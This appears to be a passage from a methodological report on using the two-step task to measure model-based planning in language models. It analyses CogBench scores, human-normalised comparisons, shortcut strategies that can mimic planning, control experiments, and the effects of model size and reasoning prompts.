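Analysts can check their method by simulating players with a known w and trying to recover it. Kool and colleagues did this with 200 simulated players of a redesigned task and found a correlation of 0.68 between the true and estimated values, so the estimates captured a little under half of the variation in w. A study of language models should run the same check with its own number of rounds and sessions, since 20-round sessions give the program far less data than the games people play. Kwon and colleagues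 also check whether two settings are so closely correlated across players that they measure the same thing.

The hybrid model of Kwon and colleagues assumes the player knows the transition odds. If the prompt doesn't state them, a language model that plans well but with the wrong odds may get a low w. Kool and colleagues handled a similar problem by assuming that people started with no view about the routes, then adopted one of two 70/30 maps based on the transitions they had seen. The same assumption would suit a text version with neutral ship names.

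### Comparing a score with people

A raw b3 of 0.4 means little to most readers, so Coda-Forno and colleagues present their results on a human-normalised scale. A random agent gets 0 on it and the average human participant gets 1. The formula that does this is:

human-normalised score = (model's score − random agent's score) / (average human score − random agent's score)

A random agent's b3 is 0 on average, so the formula for model-basedness reduces to the model's b3 divided by the human b3. If people averaged 0.4, a model with a b3 of 0.8 would score 2 and one with 0.2 would score 0.5. The division also removes the coding problem, as long as the analyst coded the human and model data the same way. Using 0/1 coding for one and −1/1 for the other would make the score wrong by a factor of four.

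A small human score makes the normalised score unstable. Suppose people average 0.2 and a model scores 0.3, both with a standard error of 0.05. The normalised score is 1.5, but its standard error is about 0.45, so the model could easily be at the human level. Error bars that include only the model's uncertainty would be too narrow.

The human average is also a reference point, not a target. People mix strategies and differ widely, so a score of 1 doesn't describe any particular person, and a score of 2 means a stronger interaction but not necessarily better play. A fair comparison also requires matching conditions. In Daw and colleagues' study, participants practised for 50 rounds with other pictures, then played a game ten times as long as a CogBench session, which includes no practice. A model could therefore score below 1 simply because it had less time to learn.

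### Why reward is no substitute

The amount of treasure a player finds doesn't show how it plans, because model-based and model-free players earn the same on average, as Coda-Forno and colleagues pointed out. Simulations of the original game support this. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) tuned a model-free and a model-based player to earn as much as possible. The model-free player won in 55.8% of rounds and the model-based one in 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than a player who chose at random in the first stage and learned only in the second. The first-stage choice, which reveals a player's strategy, therefore has almost no effect on its earnings.

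Kool and colleagues found the same across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness. The result also held in people who played the original game. The correlation between their w and their earnings was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Going from a w of 0 to a w of 1 added only 0.002 to a predicted reward rate of 0.52.

Coda-Forno and colleagues nevertheless suggest that performance can indicate model-basedness, because in their main comparison the proprietary models that could solve the task also scored high on b3. This is hard to reconcile with their remark about equal earnings. Reward and b3 probably rise together here because reward separates models that learn something from models that learn nothing. A model that picks at random gets little treasure and a b3 of 0, while a capable model may do well on both. But a good model-free learner would earn just as much as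 a planner, so you couldn't infer its strategy from its earnings.

### A version in which planning pays

The lack of a payoff creates a further difficulty for anyone interpreting a low score. A player who could plan has no reason to bother, so model-free play may show a lack of incentive and not a lack of ability. Kool and colleagues identified five features of the original game that make planning unprofitable:

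- The reward odds are too similar. Between 25% and 75%, two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average, and widening the range to 0–100% doubles the difference.
- The odds drift so slowly that a model-free player can keep up with them.
- Rare transitions send a planner to the wrong place in 30% of rounds.
- Each place has two options, so both places usually have a fairly good one and it matters less which place the player reaches.
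- A win or a loss carries little information about an option's true value.

They simulated all 32 combinations of keeping or changing these five features. Changing one made little difference, but changing all five strengthened the link between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

In the resulting game, each round starts at random with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. Each planet has a single alien, who gives the player between −4 and +5 points, and the amount drifts quickly. There are no rare transitions, so the game tests planning by whether a player uses what it learned with one pair when choosing from the other. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and earns 5 points, and the next round offers the second pair. A model-based player knows which of the new ships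 goes to red and takes it. A model-free player has learned only about the ship it used, so the 5 points don't affect its choice between the new ones.

The redesign worked as intended with 199 people, 184 of whom were included in the analysis. The correlation between w and earnings rose to 0.55, and the predicted reward rose from 0.58 points per round at a w of 0 to 1.25 at a w of 1. The median w was 0.48, compared with 0.27 in the original game. People may have planned more because planning earned more points, but Kool and colleagues caution that the deterministic transitions or the negative points could also have prompted planning.

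For language models, the redesign would make a low score more informative, because a model that could plan would lose points by not planning. But without rare transitions, the analyst cannot run the regression for b3. Comparing stay probabilities between the two pairs of ships does not cleanly separate model-based from model-free players, because a model-free player also tends to return to a planet that has just given a high reward, even from the other pair. Such a planet has often given high rewards for a while, so the player has already learned to favor both ships that go there. The analyst therefore has to fit a choice model and estimate w, or use a regression that also accounts for earlier rewards.

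Akam and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps the rare transitions. In their reduced task, common transitions happen 80% of the time and rare ones 20%, and each place has only one option. The chance of a reward is 80% in one place and 20% in the other, and these chances swap from time to time. A tuned model-based player won 64.9% of rounds, and a tuned model-free player won 59.4%. Kool and colleagues object that the model-based player's advantage depends on a low learning rate and consistent choices, and that people may learn to anticipate the swaps.

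| Version | Transitions | Options in each place | Does planning pay? | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70/30 | two | no | b3 or w |
| Akam and colleagues | 80/20 | one | yes, for some players | b3 with a correction, or w |
| Kool and colleagues | certain, from two starting points | one | yes | w |

A researcher can use more than one version of the game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* used human data from both the original and a version in which planning earns more reward, to check that its findings held in each. A language model could also play both, and a higher w in the second version would suggest that it can plan but doesn't always do so. An analyst using the reduced task needs the correction in the table because even a purely model-free player produced a clear interaction between reward and transition in simulations by Akam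 and colleagues.

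## Ruling out false signs of planning

A player can get a positive score on the two-step task without ever working out where its actions lead, and a player that always works this out can get a low score. Simulations have shown several ways this can happen, and the wording of the text version adds another.

### A preference for the better ship

In Akam and colleagues' reduced task, even a purely model-free agent showed a clear interaction between reward and transition (p < 10⁻¹⁰), although it used only the reward to update the value of its first choice.

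The cause is the player's preference before the round began. Suppose one planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each ship reaches its usual planet 80% of the time. The player has come to prefer the ship that usually flies to the better planet. Whatever happened in the last round, it stays with that ship with probability 0.8 and with the other ship with probability 0.4, so it takes the better ship in three rounds out of four. On the better ship, 64% of rounds combine a common transition with treasure, and only 4% combine a rare transition with treasure. On the worse ship, each combination makes up 16% of rounds. So when treasure follows a common transition, the player was usually already on its preferred ship.

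| Previous round | Share of these rounds on the better ship | Stay probability |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, treasure | 92% | 0.77 |
| Rare transition, treasure | 43% | 0.57 |
| Common transition, junk | 43% | 0.57 |
| Rare transition, junk | 92% | 0.77 |

These stay probabilities give a b3 of 0.40, although the player neither plans nor reacts to the last round.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, trace the effect to unequal reward odds. Simulated model-free players showed the interaction when the odds were fixed at 80% in one place and 20% in the other, but not when they were fixed at 50% in both. Odds that change too slowly for the length of the game have the same effect as fixed, unequal odds.

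A 20-round session with a language model comes close to that condition, because the odds hardly move in that time. Even so, the distortion should be small in the original game. The odds for the best aliens on the two planets differ by about 13 percentage points on average, and because each ship often lands on the wrong planet, the odds for the ships differ by only about 5. In the reduced task, the ships differ by 36 points. With typical odds from the original game, the player in the table would score about 0.08, and a real model-free player is unlikely to become as sure as that player of a ship that is only 5 points better. Akam and colleagues found the false interaction in the original game, but it was too weak, in their view, to threaten existing studies of people.

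Their correction, proposed in an earlier study of people, adds a predictor to the regression for whether the player's last choice was the better one. In the example above, the player stays with a probability of 0.8 in every round on the better ship, so the interaction vanishes once the regression takes the ship into account. In the simulations, the correction removed the model-free player's interaction (p = 0.67) and reduced the planner's by about a third. When the reward odds drifted instead of swapping, a yes-or-no predictor was not enough, and Akam and colleagues had to use the size of the difference in reward odds. The new predictor overlaps with the interaction, so reliable estimates may need more data.

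Feher da Silva and Hare add two other predictors, one for the player's first-stage choice and one for the place it led to. That works if the same option is better throughout. In pooled sessions with a language model, the better ship changes from session to session, so a single coefficient for planet X would average out the preference it should capture. The correction that Akam and colleagues tested suits pooled sessions better, and it is easy to apply because the program that runs the game has the true odds.

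### Planners with the wrong picture of the game

The opposite mistake is to see habit in a player that plans. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, gave two groups of 21 and 24 people the game with its original odds but fuller instructions. A story about spaceships or magic carpets explained how the game worked and gave a reason for the rare transitions. The median mixing weight was 0.79 with the spaceships and 0.76 with the carpets, compared with 0.39 in the study by Daw and colleagues. Planning earned no more than in the original game, so a higher payoff for planning cannot explain the difference.

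In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an article for general readers, the two researchers recall that they were studying habits when they got results that neither model-based nor model-free learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task and rewrote the instructions as a story. They expected this to reduce confusion, but to their surprise, the signs of model-free learning also disappeared. The groups were small, however, and psychologists still disagree about whether good instructions remove model-free choice altogether.

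Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with incorrect models of the task to show how confusion could be mistaken for habit. In one planner's model, choosing a certain first-stage symbol halved the value of everything at the second stage. Another planner learned quickly after common transitions (learning rate 0.8) and slowly after rare ones (0.2). The standard analyses classified both as mixtures of model-based and model-free choice, although neither had any model-free component.

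A small calculation shows how the second planner misleads the analyst. Give each planet one alien, start all values at 0.5, and set the consistency parameter β to 5. After one round, the stay probabilities are:

| Planner | Common, treasure | Rare, treasure | Common, junk | Rare, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.5 throughout | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Learning rate 0.8 after common, 0.2 after rare | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

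Both planners have a b3 of a little under 0.5. Averaged over the two transitions, the first planner stays equally often after treasure and junk, while the second stays 57% of the time after treasure and 43% after junk. This gap arises only because the second planner learns less from flights that went astray, but an analyst would read it as a model-free share.

CogBench's instructions don't explain rare transitions, so a language model could easily misunderstand the game. It might ignore a rare transition as a fluke, or take it as evidence that the route has changed. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that updated its estimate of the routes after every transition. When the latest transition dominated that estimate, the interaction between reward and transition shrank, and each had a stronger separate effect. A mixed pattern in a language model is therefore weak evidence of model-free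 choice unless the prompt explained the transitions.

An effect of the transition alone doesn't necessarily indicate confusion. Feher da Silva and Hare show that even a correct planner repeats its choice of ship less often after common transitions than after rare ones when the reward probabilities of the best options in the two places add up to more than 1. If a planner expects treasure more often than not, junk lowers its estimate by more than treasure raises it. This makes the planner less likely to choose the same ship again after a common transition and more likely to do so after a rare one.

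### Planning whole sequences

A planner can also look model-free if it chooses both moves of a round in advance, because it then tends to repeat them after any win. Morris and Cushman explain that Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed this kind of planning as a full replacement for model-free learning in people. The player has six options in each round: one of the two first moves alone, or one of four complete sequences such as "left, then left".

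Morris and Cushman found that sequence planning's resemblance to model-free choice depends on all-or-nothing rewards. With such rewards, a player can classify each end state as rewarded or unrewarded and ignore the path that led to it. If rewards range from −5 to 5 points, this method requires tracking 11 end states and 44 probabilities, and remembering the path becomes more natural. In simulations, sequence planners that remembered the path no longer looked model-free. People who played with graded points showed signs of both sequence planning and genuine model-free choice, so sequence planning explains part of human habit but doesn't replace model-free learning.

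Rewards in the text version are also all-or-nothing, either treasure or junk, so the same false sign of planning could appear there, though less easily. A person can press the left key on either screen, but each alien in the spaceship prompt has its own letter and lives on only one planet. A plan to fly to X and trade with alien F fails if the ship lands on Y. Only a plan based on position, such as always choosing the first alien offered, would still work after a rare landing. An analyst can look for such a plan by checking whether the model's second-stage choice repeats the position it chose in the previous round, even after landing on the other planet.

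### What the average human stands for

In CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues set the average human score at 1. If that average depends on how well the game was explained, so does every other score. Feher da Silva and Hare report that the interaction coefficient in both of their groups was 5.9 times as large as in the data from *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* If a language model's coefficient were three times that of the people in the older data, its human-normalised score would be 3, and a reader would conclude that it plans far more than people do. Measured against people who had heard the full story, the same choices would score about 0.5.

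It would also be unfair to judge every model against the better-instructed group, because those people knew why ships go astray and a model given the short prompt does not. Giving people and models the same text makes the comparison cleaner. Where that is impossible, researchers should at least report what their human participants had read.

### The planet-name shortcut

Akam and colleagues also simulated a player that follows a fixed rule but appears to plan. Through ordinary model-free learning, it learns separate values for the two first choices in each of four situations, defined by whether the last trial ended in place *a* or place *b* and whether it was rewarded. It learns to choose the option that usually leads to the place it just visited if it was rewarded there, and the other option if it was not. Correcting for better and worse choices does not distinguish this player from a planner,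 because its choices do depend on the combination of reward and place.

Akam and colleagues thought people were unlikely to use this cue in the standard game, because it becomes useful only after long experience. Most participants are told how the game works and then play only about 200 rounds. In the original game, a simulated player that had to learn the cue showed only a weak interaction.

A language model that reads ships' destinations in their names does not need that experience. What follows is an original analysis of the prompt's wording, not a published result. Consider the rule "board for the planet where treasure was last found, and after junk board for the other planet", applied to the outcome of the previous round:

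| Previous round | Next ship under the rule | Stay probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ship to X, landed on X, treasure | X | 1 |
| Ship to X, landed on Y, treasure | Y | 0 |
| Ship to X, landed on X, junk | Y | 0 |
| Ship to X, landed on Y, junk | X | 1 |

The score is b3 = (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2, the highest possible, even though the player has not estimated how often ships miss their planet or how often any alien has treasure. Real planners score well below 2, so a score close to 2 is a reason to suspect that the player is not planning.

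The rule can affect b3 even if a model follows it only some of the time. If a model follows the rule in a fraction f of rounds and picks a ship at random in the rest, its b3 is 2f. Following the rule in one round out of ten gives a b3 of 0.2, which is about the highest value consistent with GPT-3's results in the spaceship story.

An even simpler rule is to board the ship for the planet that last appeared next to "treasure" and ignore junk. Its stay probabilities are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so b3 is 1. The transition makes a large difference after treasure and none after junk. GPT-3's choices also depended more on the transition after treasure than after junk, so the published numbers are consistent with both this rule and planning.

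Including earlier rounds in a regression helps detect the first of these rules. Akam and colleagues found that a planner's choices depend gradually less on rounds further back, while the cue player's choices depend only on the last round. The treasure-following rule is harder to detect this way, because the last treasure may have come several rounds earlier.

Even that check would not detect a more elaborate rule. Akam and colleagues simulated a player that assumes one place is currently the good one, updates its belief about which place that is after each round, and has a fixed choice for each possibility. Its behaviour closely resembled a planner's. Fitting models of both players to the choices distinguished them, but this used 100,000 simulated rounds per player, and the differences were small in the original game. CogBench's default of 100 sessions gives only 2,000 rounds per language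 model.

### Whether a name counts as a model

One could reply that a player who uses the planet's name is using a model of the game, which the prompt supplied. A ship called "to planet Y" usually flies to Y, so the name is true information about where an action leads. Someone who follows a road sign to the airport is likewise choosing by destination, even if somebody else worked out the route. The rule can also look like planning with a poor memory, where the player values the planet that just gave a reward, forgets everything older, and takes the ship that goes there.

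A player can follow the rule without connecting ships to destinations. It only has to find the planet's name next to "treasure" and repeat it. Its choices do not depend on where the ship goes, so it would choose the same way if the ship "to planet Y" always flew to X. Da Pelo and colleagues hold that solving the task requires an internal representation of the transitions, and they treat switching after a rare reward as characteristic of a model-based strategy. But the cue player can make that switch without any such representation.

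Akam and colleagues describe their more elaborate player's belief about which place is good as a form of world model, because it lets the player approximate planning with little computation. They still do not call the player model-based, because it never predicts where a choice will lead.

Both sides can agree to test this by stating in the prompt that the name is wrong. A language model that uses the name as information about the route should then stop relying on it, while one that only matches words will keep relying on it. In the standard game, the name never conflicts with the route, so the score cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

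### Controls to run

A limited search for work published since 2025 found no study that ran these controls on language models in the two-step task. The nearest precedent is the second cover story that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3. Most of the controls need only a few changes to the prompt, and different players should get different results on them. In the table, the "name rule" is the first of the two shortcuts above, and the instructions state the true routes and odds.

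| Change to the game | Planner | Name rule | Model-free player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | b3 above 0 | b3 = 2 | b3 near 0 |
| Arbitrary ship names | b3 above 0 | does not apply | b3 near 0 |
| Misleading ship names | b3 above 0 | b3 = −2 | b3 near 0 |
| 50/50 transitions | b3 near 0 | b3 = 2 | b3 near 0 |
| Announced swap of routes | changes ship at once | follows the name as before | keeps its old preference |

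Studies with people usually use arbitrary names. Dück and colleagues, for example, had participants choose between cartoon spaceships. If a language model's b3 persists when the options are renamed as a red and a green ship, the model must have connected each ship with its destination. If b3 falls to zero, the four stay probabilities help explain why. A model that copies the ship from the last line with treasure will now stay after every treasure, including treasure after a rare transition, so copying that looked like planning under the old names will now look like habit. A model that stays equally often in all four situations is not using the outcomes.

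Misleading names best separate a planner from a player that follows the name rule. Suppose the ship "to planet X" usually flies to Y. A player takes it, lands on Y as usual and finds treasure. If it follows the name rule, it next picks the ship "to planet Y", which is a switch after a rewarded common transition. The other three cases reverse in the same way, so b3 becomes −2 for this player. A planner that knows the true routes still gets a positive score. The instructions have to state those routes, because otherwise a sensible planner would begin by trusting the names and get a negative score despite planning. Contradictory names may also confuse a weak model, so a score near zero would be hard to interpret.

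If each ship is equally likely to reach either planet, the two ships are equally good whatever the planets are worth, so planning gives no reason to prefer one. The analyst counts a landing on the planet in the ship's name as "common" and runs the usual regression. If reward and transition type still interact after the prompt has said that both ships land at random, correct planning cannot be the cause. The interaction would suggest that the model is relying on the ships' names.

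Akam and colleagues suggested reversing the transitions during the game, so that a fixed rule linking the place of reward to the next choice stops working. With a language model, a researcher can announce the swap in the prompt: "From today, the red ship flies to the planet the green ship used to serve, and the other way round." The first choice after the announcement is the most informative, because the model has had no chance to learn from new rewards. The researcher can also present the same history with and without the announcement and compare the answers, which is impossible with people because they would remember the first round. A planner should prefer one ship with the announcement and the other without it. A model that gives the same answer both times has either ignored the new routes or misread the announcement. Asking it where each ship now flies would reveal a misreading.

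A model may also score well because it has read about the task, and a new cover story can help check for this. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that programs generate many of CogBench's experiments afresh, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. But a model given a fresh sequence of treasure and junk may still know the strategy, since papers about the task explain at length what a model-based player does after a rare transition. The magic carpet story that Binz and Schulz used wasn't new either, because Feher da Silva and Hare had presented a magic carpet version of the task by 2018. A story about ferries and market stalls with the same odds would be a better test. If the score drops, familiar wording probably helped. If it holds, memorised wording is a less likely explanation, though a capable model might still recognise the task's structure.

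Before spending money on any of this, a researcher can run simulated players through the same program and regression. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend doing so for every altered version of the game, because small changes can alter the results expected from each strategy. For a language-model study, the simulated players should include a planner, a model-free player, both shortcut rules, a player that always picks planet X and one that picks at random. Each should play the same number of sessions as the language model, with the same session length, starting odds and drift. If the simulated model-free player scores 0.06 under those conditions, that is the baseline for the design, and the same score from a language model is not evidence of planning.

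## Comparing models

CogBench contains the largest comparison of language models on the two-step task found in a search for this report. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran 100 sessions with each of 35 models at temperature 0. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and many versions of Meta's Llama 2. Companies have since released several newer generations, so the results provide little information about current models.

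The count of 35 comes from the preprint. Coda-Forno and colleagues report 40 in the version published at the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference, so its estimates may differ somewhat from the preprint's.

### How the models scored against people

Six of the 35 models were proprietary, with private weights. Those of the six that could solve the task scored at least as high on model-basedness as the average person, and GPT-4 scored well above that. Coda-Forno and colleagues chart the scores of single models but print no numbers for them, so they don't give the exact size of GPT-4's lead. They also don't state a cutoff for solving the task. The finding covers at most six models, chosen partly by how much treasure they found.

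GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human-level rewards in five of CogBench's six scored tasks, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the ten behavioural measures. In one slot-machine game, nearly all of these models earned more than people but, unlike people, hardly explored the less familiar machine.

### What a score above 1 means

Human players average 1 and are usually thought to mix planning with habit. A model that scores 2 may rely less on habit than they do, or it may just choose more consistently.

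The table gives rough values of b3 for four players, calculated with the hybrid model from the chapter on scoring. Each player knows the routes, starts with every value at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.4, and chooses a ship again after completing one round. The first player's mixing weight and consistency are close to the medians that Daw and colleagues found in people, and its score is set to 1.

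| Player | w | β | b3 | Relative to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.4 | 5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Same mixture, more consistent | 0.4 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Same mixture, perfectly consistent | 0.4 | no limit | 0 | 0 |
| Pure planner, as erratic as a person | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

The raw values are small because they reflect a single round of learning, so the ratios are more informative. A player with exactly the human mixture can outscore a pure planner if it follows its preferences more strictly. If it follows them perfectly, its score falls to 0 because it stays after every reward and switches after every loss. In a real session the values differ from round to round, which would make that last result less extreme.

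A language model at temperature 0 follows its preferences about as strictly as it can, unlike people. GPT-4's high score could therefore mean that it plans more than people do, or that it mixes model-based and model-free reasoning much as they do but chooses more consistently. The score could also come from the planet-name shortcut, which produces the highest possible b3. Fitting w and β separately would help distinguish the first two explanations, but Coda-Forno and colleagues report only the interaction. To test for the shortcut, a researcher would have to rename the ships.

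### Why the regression groups models

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a second regression to find out which features of a model are associated with a high score. Each data point is one language model, and the features include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, the usual measure of a model's size), the amount of training data, and whether the maker fine-tuned the model on computer code. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised set of texts.

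Many of the 35 models are fine-tuned versions of others in the set. Ten of them are Llama 2 7B or models derived from it. If Llama 2 7B tends to pick planet X whatever happens, most of the other nine probably do too. An ordinary regression would treat these as ten independent pieces of evidence that small models don't plan, when they amount to little more than one.

A multilevel regression deals with this by giving each family its own offset:

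score = constant + family offset + (size effect × parameters) + (data effect × training data) + (effects of other features) + remainder

The offset accounts for whatever a base model and the models derived from it have in common. Differences within a family can then show what a modification does, for example when Llama 2 70B and its chat version play the same game.

Size is a feature for which this doesn't help, because fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged. If the families follow the base models named in the preprint's model list, every member of a family has the same size:

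| Family | Models | Listed size (billions of parameters) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1,760 | private |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 1 | 340 | private |
| Claude 2 | 1 | 200 | private |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, a family each) | 2 | 170 | private |
| Claude 1 | 1 | 100 | private |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 70 | public |
| Falcon 40B | 2 | 40 | public |
| Llama 2 34B (only its code version) | 1 | 34 | public |
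| MPT 30B | 3 | 30 | public |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 | 13 | public |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 7 | public |

The evidence on model size then comes from differences between 12 families, seven of which have only one model. Running more sessions per model would make each score more precise but would not increase the number of families.

### Size

In the regression, the coefficient for parameter count was 0.481 ± 0.22 (z = 4.2, p < 0.001), where z is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The 0.22 must be the half-width of a 95% interval, since a standard error of 0.22 would give a z of only 2.2. The interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.70, so it excludes zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues mention standardising only the performance scores in a companion analysis. If they also standardised both variables here, models one standard deviation larger were, on average, about half a standard deviation more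 model-based.

In that companion analysis, size also predicted average performance across the tasks, with a coefficient of 0.277 and a z of 14.1. The printed margin of ±0.39 doesn't fit that z and is probably a misprint for 0.039. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the two results confirm the "unequivocal importance of size".

Another reason for caution is that every model above 70 billion parameters is proprietary, while the rest have public weights. The large models therefore also differ from the small ones in their makers, their training data and the work done on them after training. Coda-Forno and colleagues treat public weights as a rough sign that a model has had little of this extra engineering. Because the two groups don't overlap in size, the regression can separate the effect of size from these other differences only by assuming that size has the same linear effect in both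 groups.

GPT-4 also has a large influence on the regression. At 1,760 billion parameters, it is more than five times the size of the next largest model, and it is also the model that scored far above people. The preprint doesn't say whether the regression used plain parameter counts or a logarithmic scale. With plain counts, GPT-4 alone would account for 92% of the variance in size across the 35 models, and the coefficient would be close to a comparison between GPT-4 and all the others. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 would account for 27% and the six proprietary models together for 56%. The preprint doesn't report a regression without GPT-4, which would show how much the result depends on that one model.

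The model sizes are uncertain, and the ones that matter most to the result are among the least reliable. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that they filled in the list from the best knowledge available to them, and that details of some proprietary models were hard or impossible to get. For example, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count.

The regression shows that the large proprietary models of 2023 had higher scores than the smaller public ones, but it can't show that adding parameters alone would raise a model's score. A size effect is still plausible, because a model has to read up to 19 lines of history and relate outcomes to ships, and a very small model may fail at that before it gets to planning.

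A comparison within one line of models would come much closer to isolating the effect of size. Llama 2 came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all from one maker and with the same listed amount of training data. The 35 models include these three sizes in four versions: the base models, the chat models, a version with an extended context (the amount of text a model can take in), and LongAlpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions about long texts. Within each version, little but size changes. If b3 were higher at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion in all four versions, size would be a much more likely cause, at least within Llama 2. The versions share their base models, though, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated families.

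Scores that stayed flat as model size increased would be harder to interpret. Planning might appear only in models larger than 70 billion parameters, or the difference between public and proprietary models might have nothing to do with size. The comparison would be uninformative if all 12 models chose at random, but that would be visible in the stay probabilities. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran all 12 models, so they have the scores needed for this test, but the preprint reports only the regression on the full set.

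### Training data and code

The regression showed no clear effect of the amount of training data on model-basedness. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that data quality may matter more than quantity, but they had no measure of quality to test this. They call on companies to disclose more about their training data.

A simpler explanation is that the amount of data hardly varied. Of the 35 models, 24 derive from Llama 2 and are listed with 2 to 2.5 trillion tokens, 19 of them with exactly 2 trillion. Most of the remaining variation comes from proprietary models, whose figures are again partly guesses. GPT-4 is listed with 1.56 trillion tokens, fewer than any of the Llama 2 models. If that figure is much too low, the regression has paired the highest known score with too little data, which could hide a real effect.

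The result for code is even less informative. Only the 7, 13 and 34 billion parameter versions of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on programs, count as trained on code. The list counts fine-tuning on code but not code in a model's original training data, so GPT-4 is classed as a model without code. The lack of a clear effect therefore means only that further training on code did not noticeably change the scores of three fairly small models. If models of that size cannot follow the game at all, training on code could not have helped them, but it might still help larger models.

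### Human feedback

Many developers also train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. RLHF could improve or worsen planning, since it rewards helpful answers but doesn't directly reward looking ahead in a game.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that, across all ten behavioural measures together, models with RLHF were on average 11.7% closer to human behaviour than models without it. RLHF was also associated with better meta-cognition (0.461 ± 0.15, z = 5.9), meaning that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. They do not report an effect of RLHF on model-basedness in either direction.

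The greater similarity to people doesn't show whether model-basedness rose or fell. Becoming more like people would mean a lower score for a model well above 1 and a higher score for a model near 0. An average over ten measures can also improve while one of them gets worse.

The effect of RLHF is hard to isolate among the six proprietary models, because all except text-davinci-002 had been trained on feedback from people or, in Claude's case, from another AI system. The Llama 2 base and chat models allow a better comparison because the two models in each pair have the same size and original training. In the 70-billion-parameter pair, Coda-Forno and colleagues find marked differences in risk-taking, patience for delayed rewards and random exploration, but similar rewards earned. They don't mention a difference in model-basedness. Even a clear difference could come from either RLHF or fine-tuning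 on conversations, because the chat model received both.

### Scores for models of 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no scores on the two-step task for any frontier model released in 2025 or 2026, though such scores may exist.

Several recent papers use the two-step task with language models but measure something other than how model-based the models are. Kwon and colleagues had a language model write theories of human choices, and Da Pelo and colleagues assessed Centaur using constraints derived from what the task requires of human players. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) measures how well models of several sizes predict people's choices in three sets of two-step data. Typical errors are around 0.5 per choice, where lower is better and guessing between two options would give 0.69. These errors don't measure model-basedness, because the best predictor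 of a habitual person is a model that predicts habitual choices. A model can therefore improve on this measure without planning more.

The newest relevant scores the search found are for Qwen3, a family of models with public weights that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran CogBench on Qwen3 models in *NeuReasoner*, mainly to study ways of prompting. When the models answered directly, without a written chain of reasoning, the 8 billion parameter model had a human-normalised score of 0.84 and the 32 billion parameter model had a score of 3.05. Within this one family, the larger model scored higher, which is the same direction as in the CogBench regression.

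This is very weak evidence, however, because each score comes from one session of about 25 rounds. If people average a raw b3 of 0.4, the standard error on the human-normalised scale is about 1.1 for each score and about 1.6 for the difference, so chance could easily produce the observed difference of 2.2. Both models also earned almost exactly what a random player earns, even though the larger one's b3 score was three times the human average.

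Scoring current models would take little computing if they answer directly. A CogBench run of 100 sessions needs 4,000 short answers, and the prompts total roughly a million words. Coda-Forno and colleagues have made their code public, but this also complicates comparisons between older and newer models, because a newer model may have been trained on CogBench's prompt, while the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not have been. The control with a fresh story is therefore especially useful for comparing new scores with old ones.

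## Testing whether prompts and thinking time raise the score

Most published scores on the two-step task come from one-word answers. Two studies compared the same models with and without the chance to reason in writing before answering. Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the prompt, while Javadov and colleagues switched on a built-in thinking mode. Model-basedness rose in both, but a higher score can also come from more consistent choices or from the planet-name shortcut.

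### Two prompts that ask for reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its steps before it answers. With each question, Coda-Forno and colleagues asked the model to break the problem into smaller steps, reason through them in at most 100 words, and then give its choice in a fixed format. For take-a-step-back prompting, which starts from general principles, they asked the model to name the key concepts behind the question in up to 60 words, then use them to reason towards a choice in another 60.

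The researchers tried chain-of-thought and take-a-step-back prompts on GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2, Llama 2 and text-bison, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They allowed 300 tokens per answer, compared with one token in the standard benchmark. Averaged over the five models, model-basedness rose by 64.59% with chain-of-thought prompting and by 118.59% with take-a-step-back prompting.

The two prompting methods ranked the other way round in a second task, in which a model estimates which of two urns a coloured ball came from. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by 9.01%, and take-a-step-back prompting raised it by 3.10%. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that working step by step helps with mathematics, while stepping back helps a model represent the abstract structure of a problem, which in the two-step task would be the map from ships to planets. They call the result an initial observation.

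The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Each prompt gives the model both an instruction and room to write, so either could explain the gain over one-word answers. A third prompt that gave the model 300 tokens to think aloud, with no other instruction, would have separated the two effects. Comparing the two existing prompts with each other is fairer because their word limits are similar. However, asking for key concepts may also lead a model to recall what it has read about the task. Using a new cover story would help to check this.

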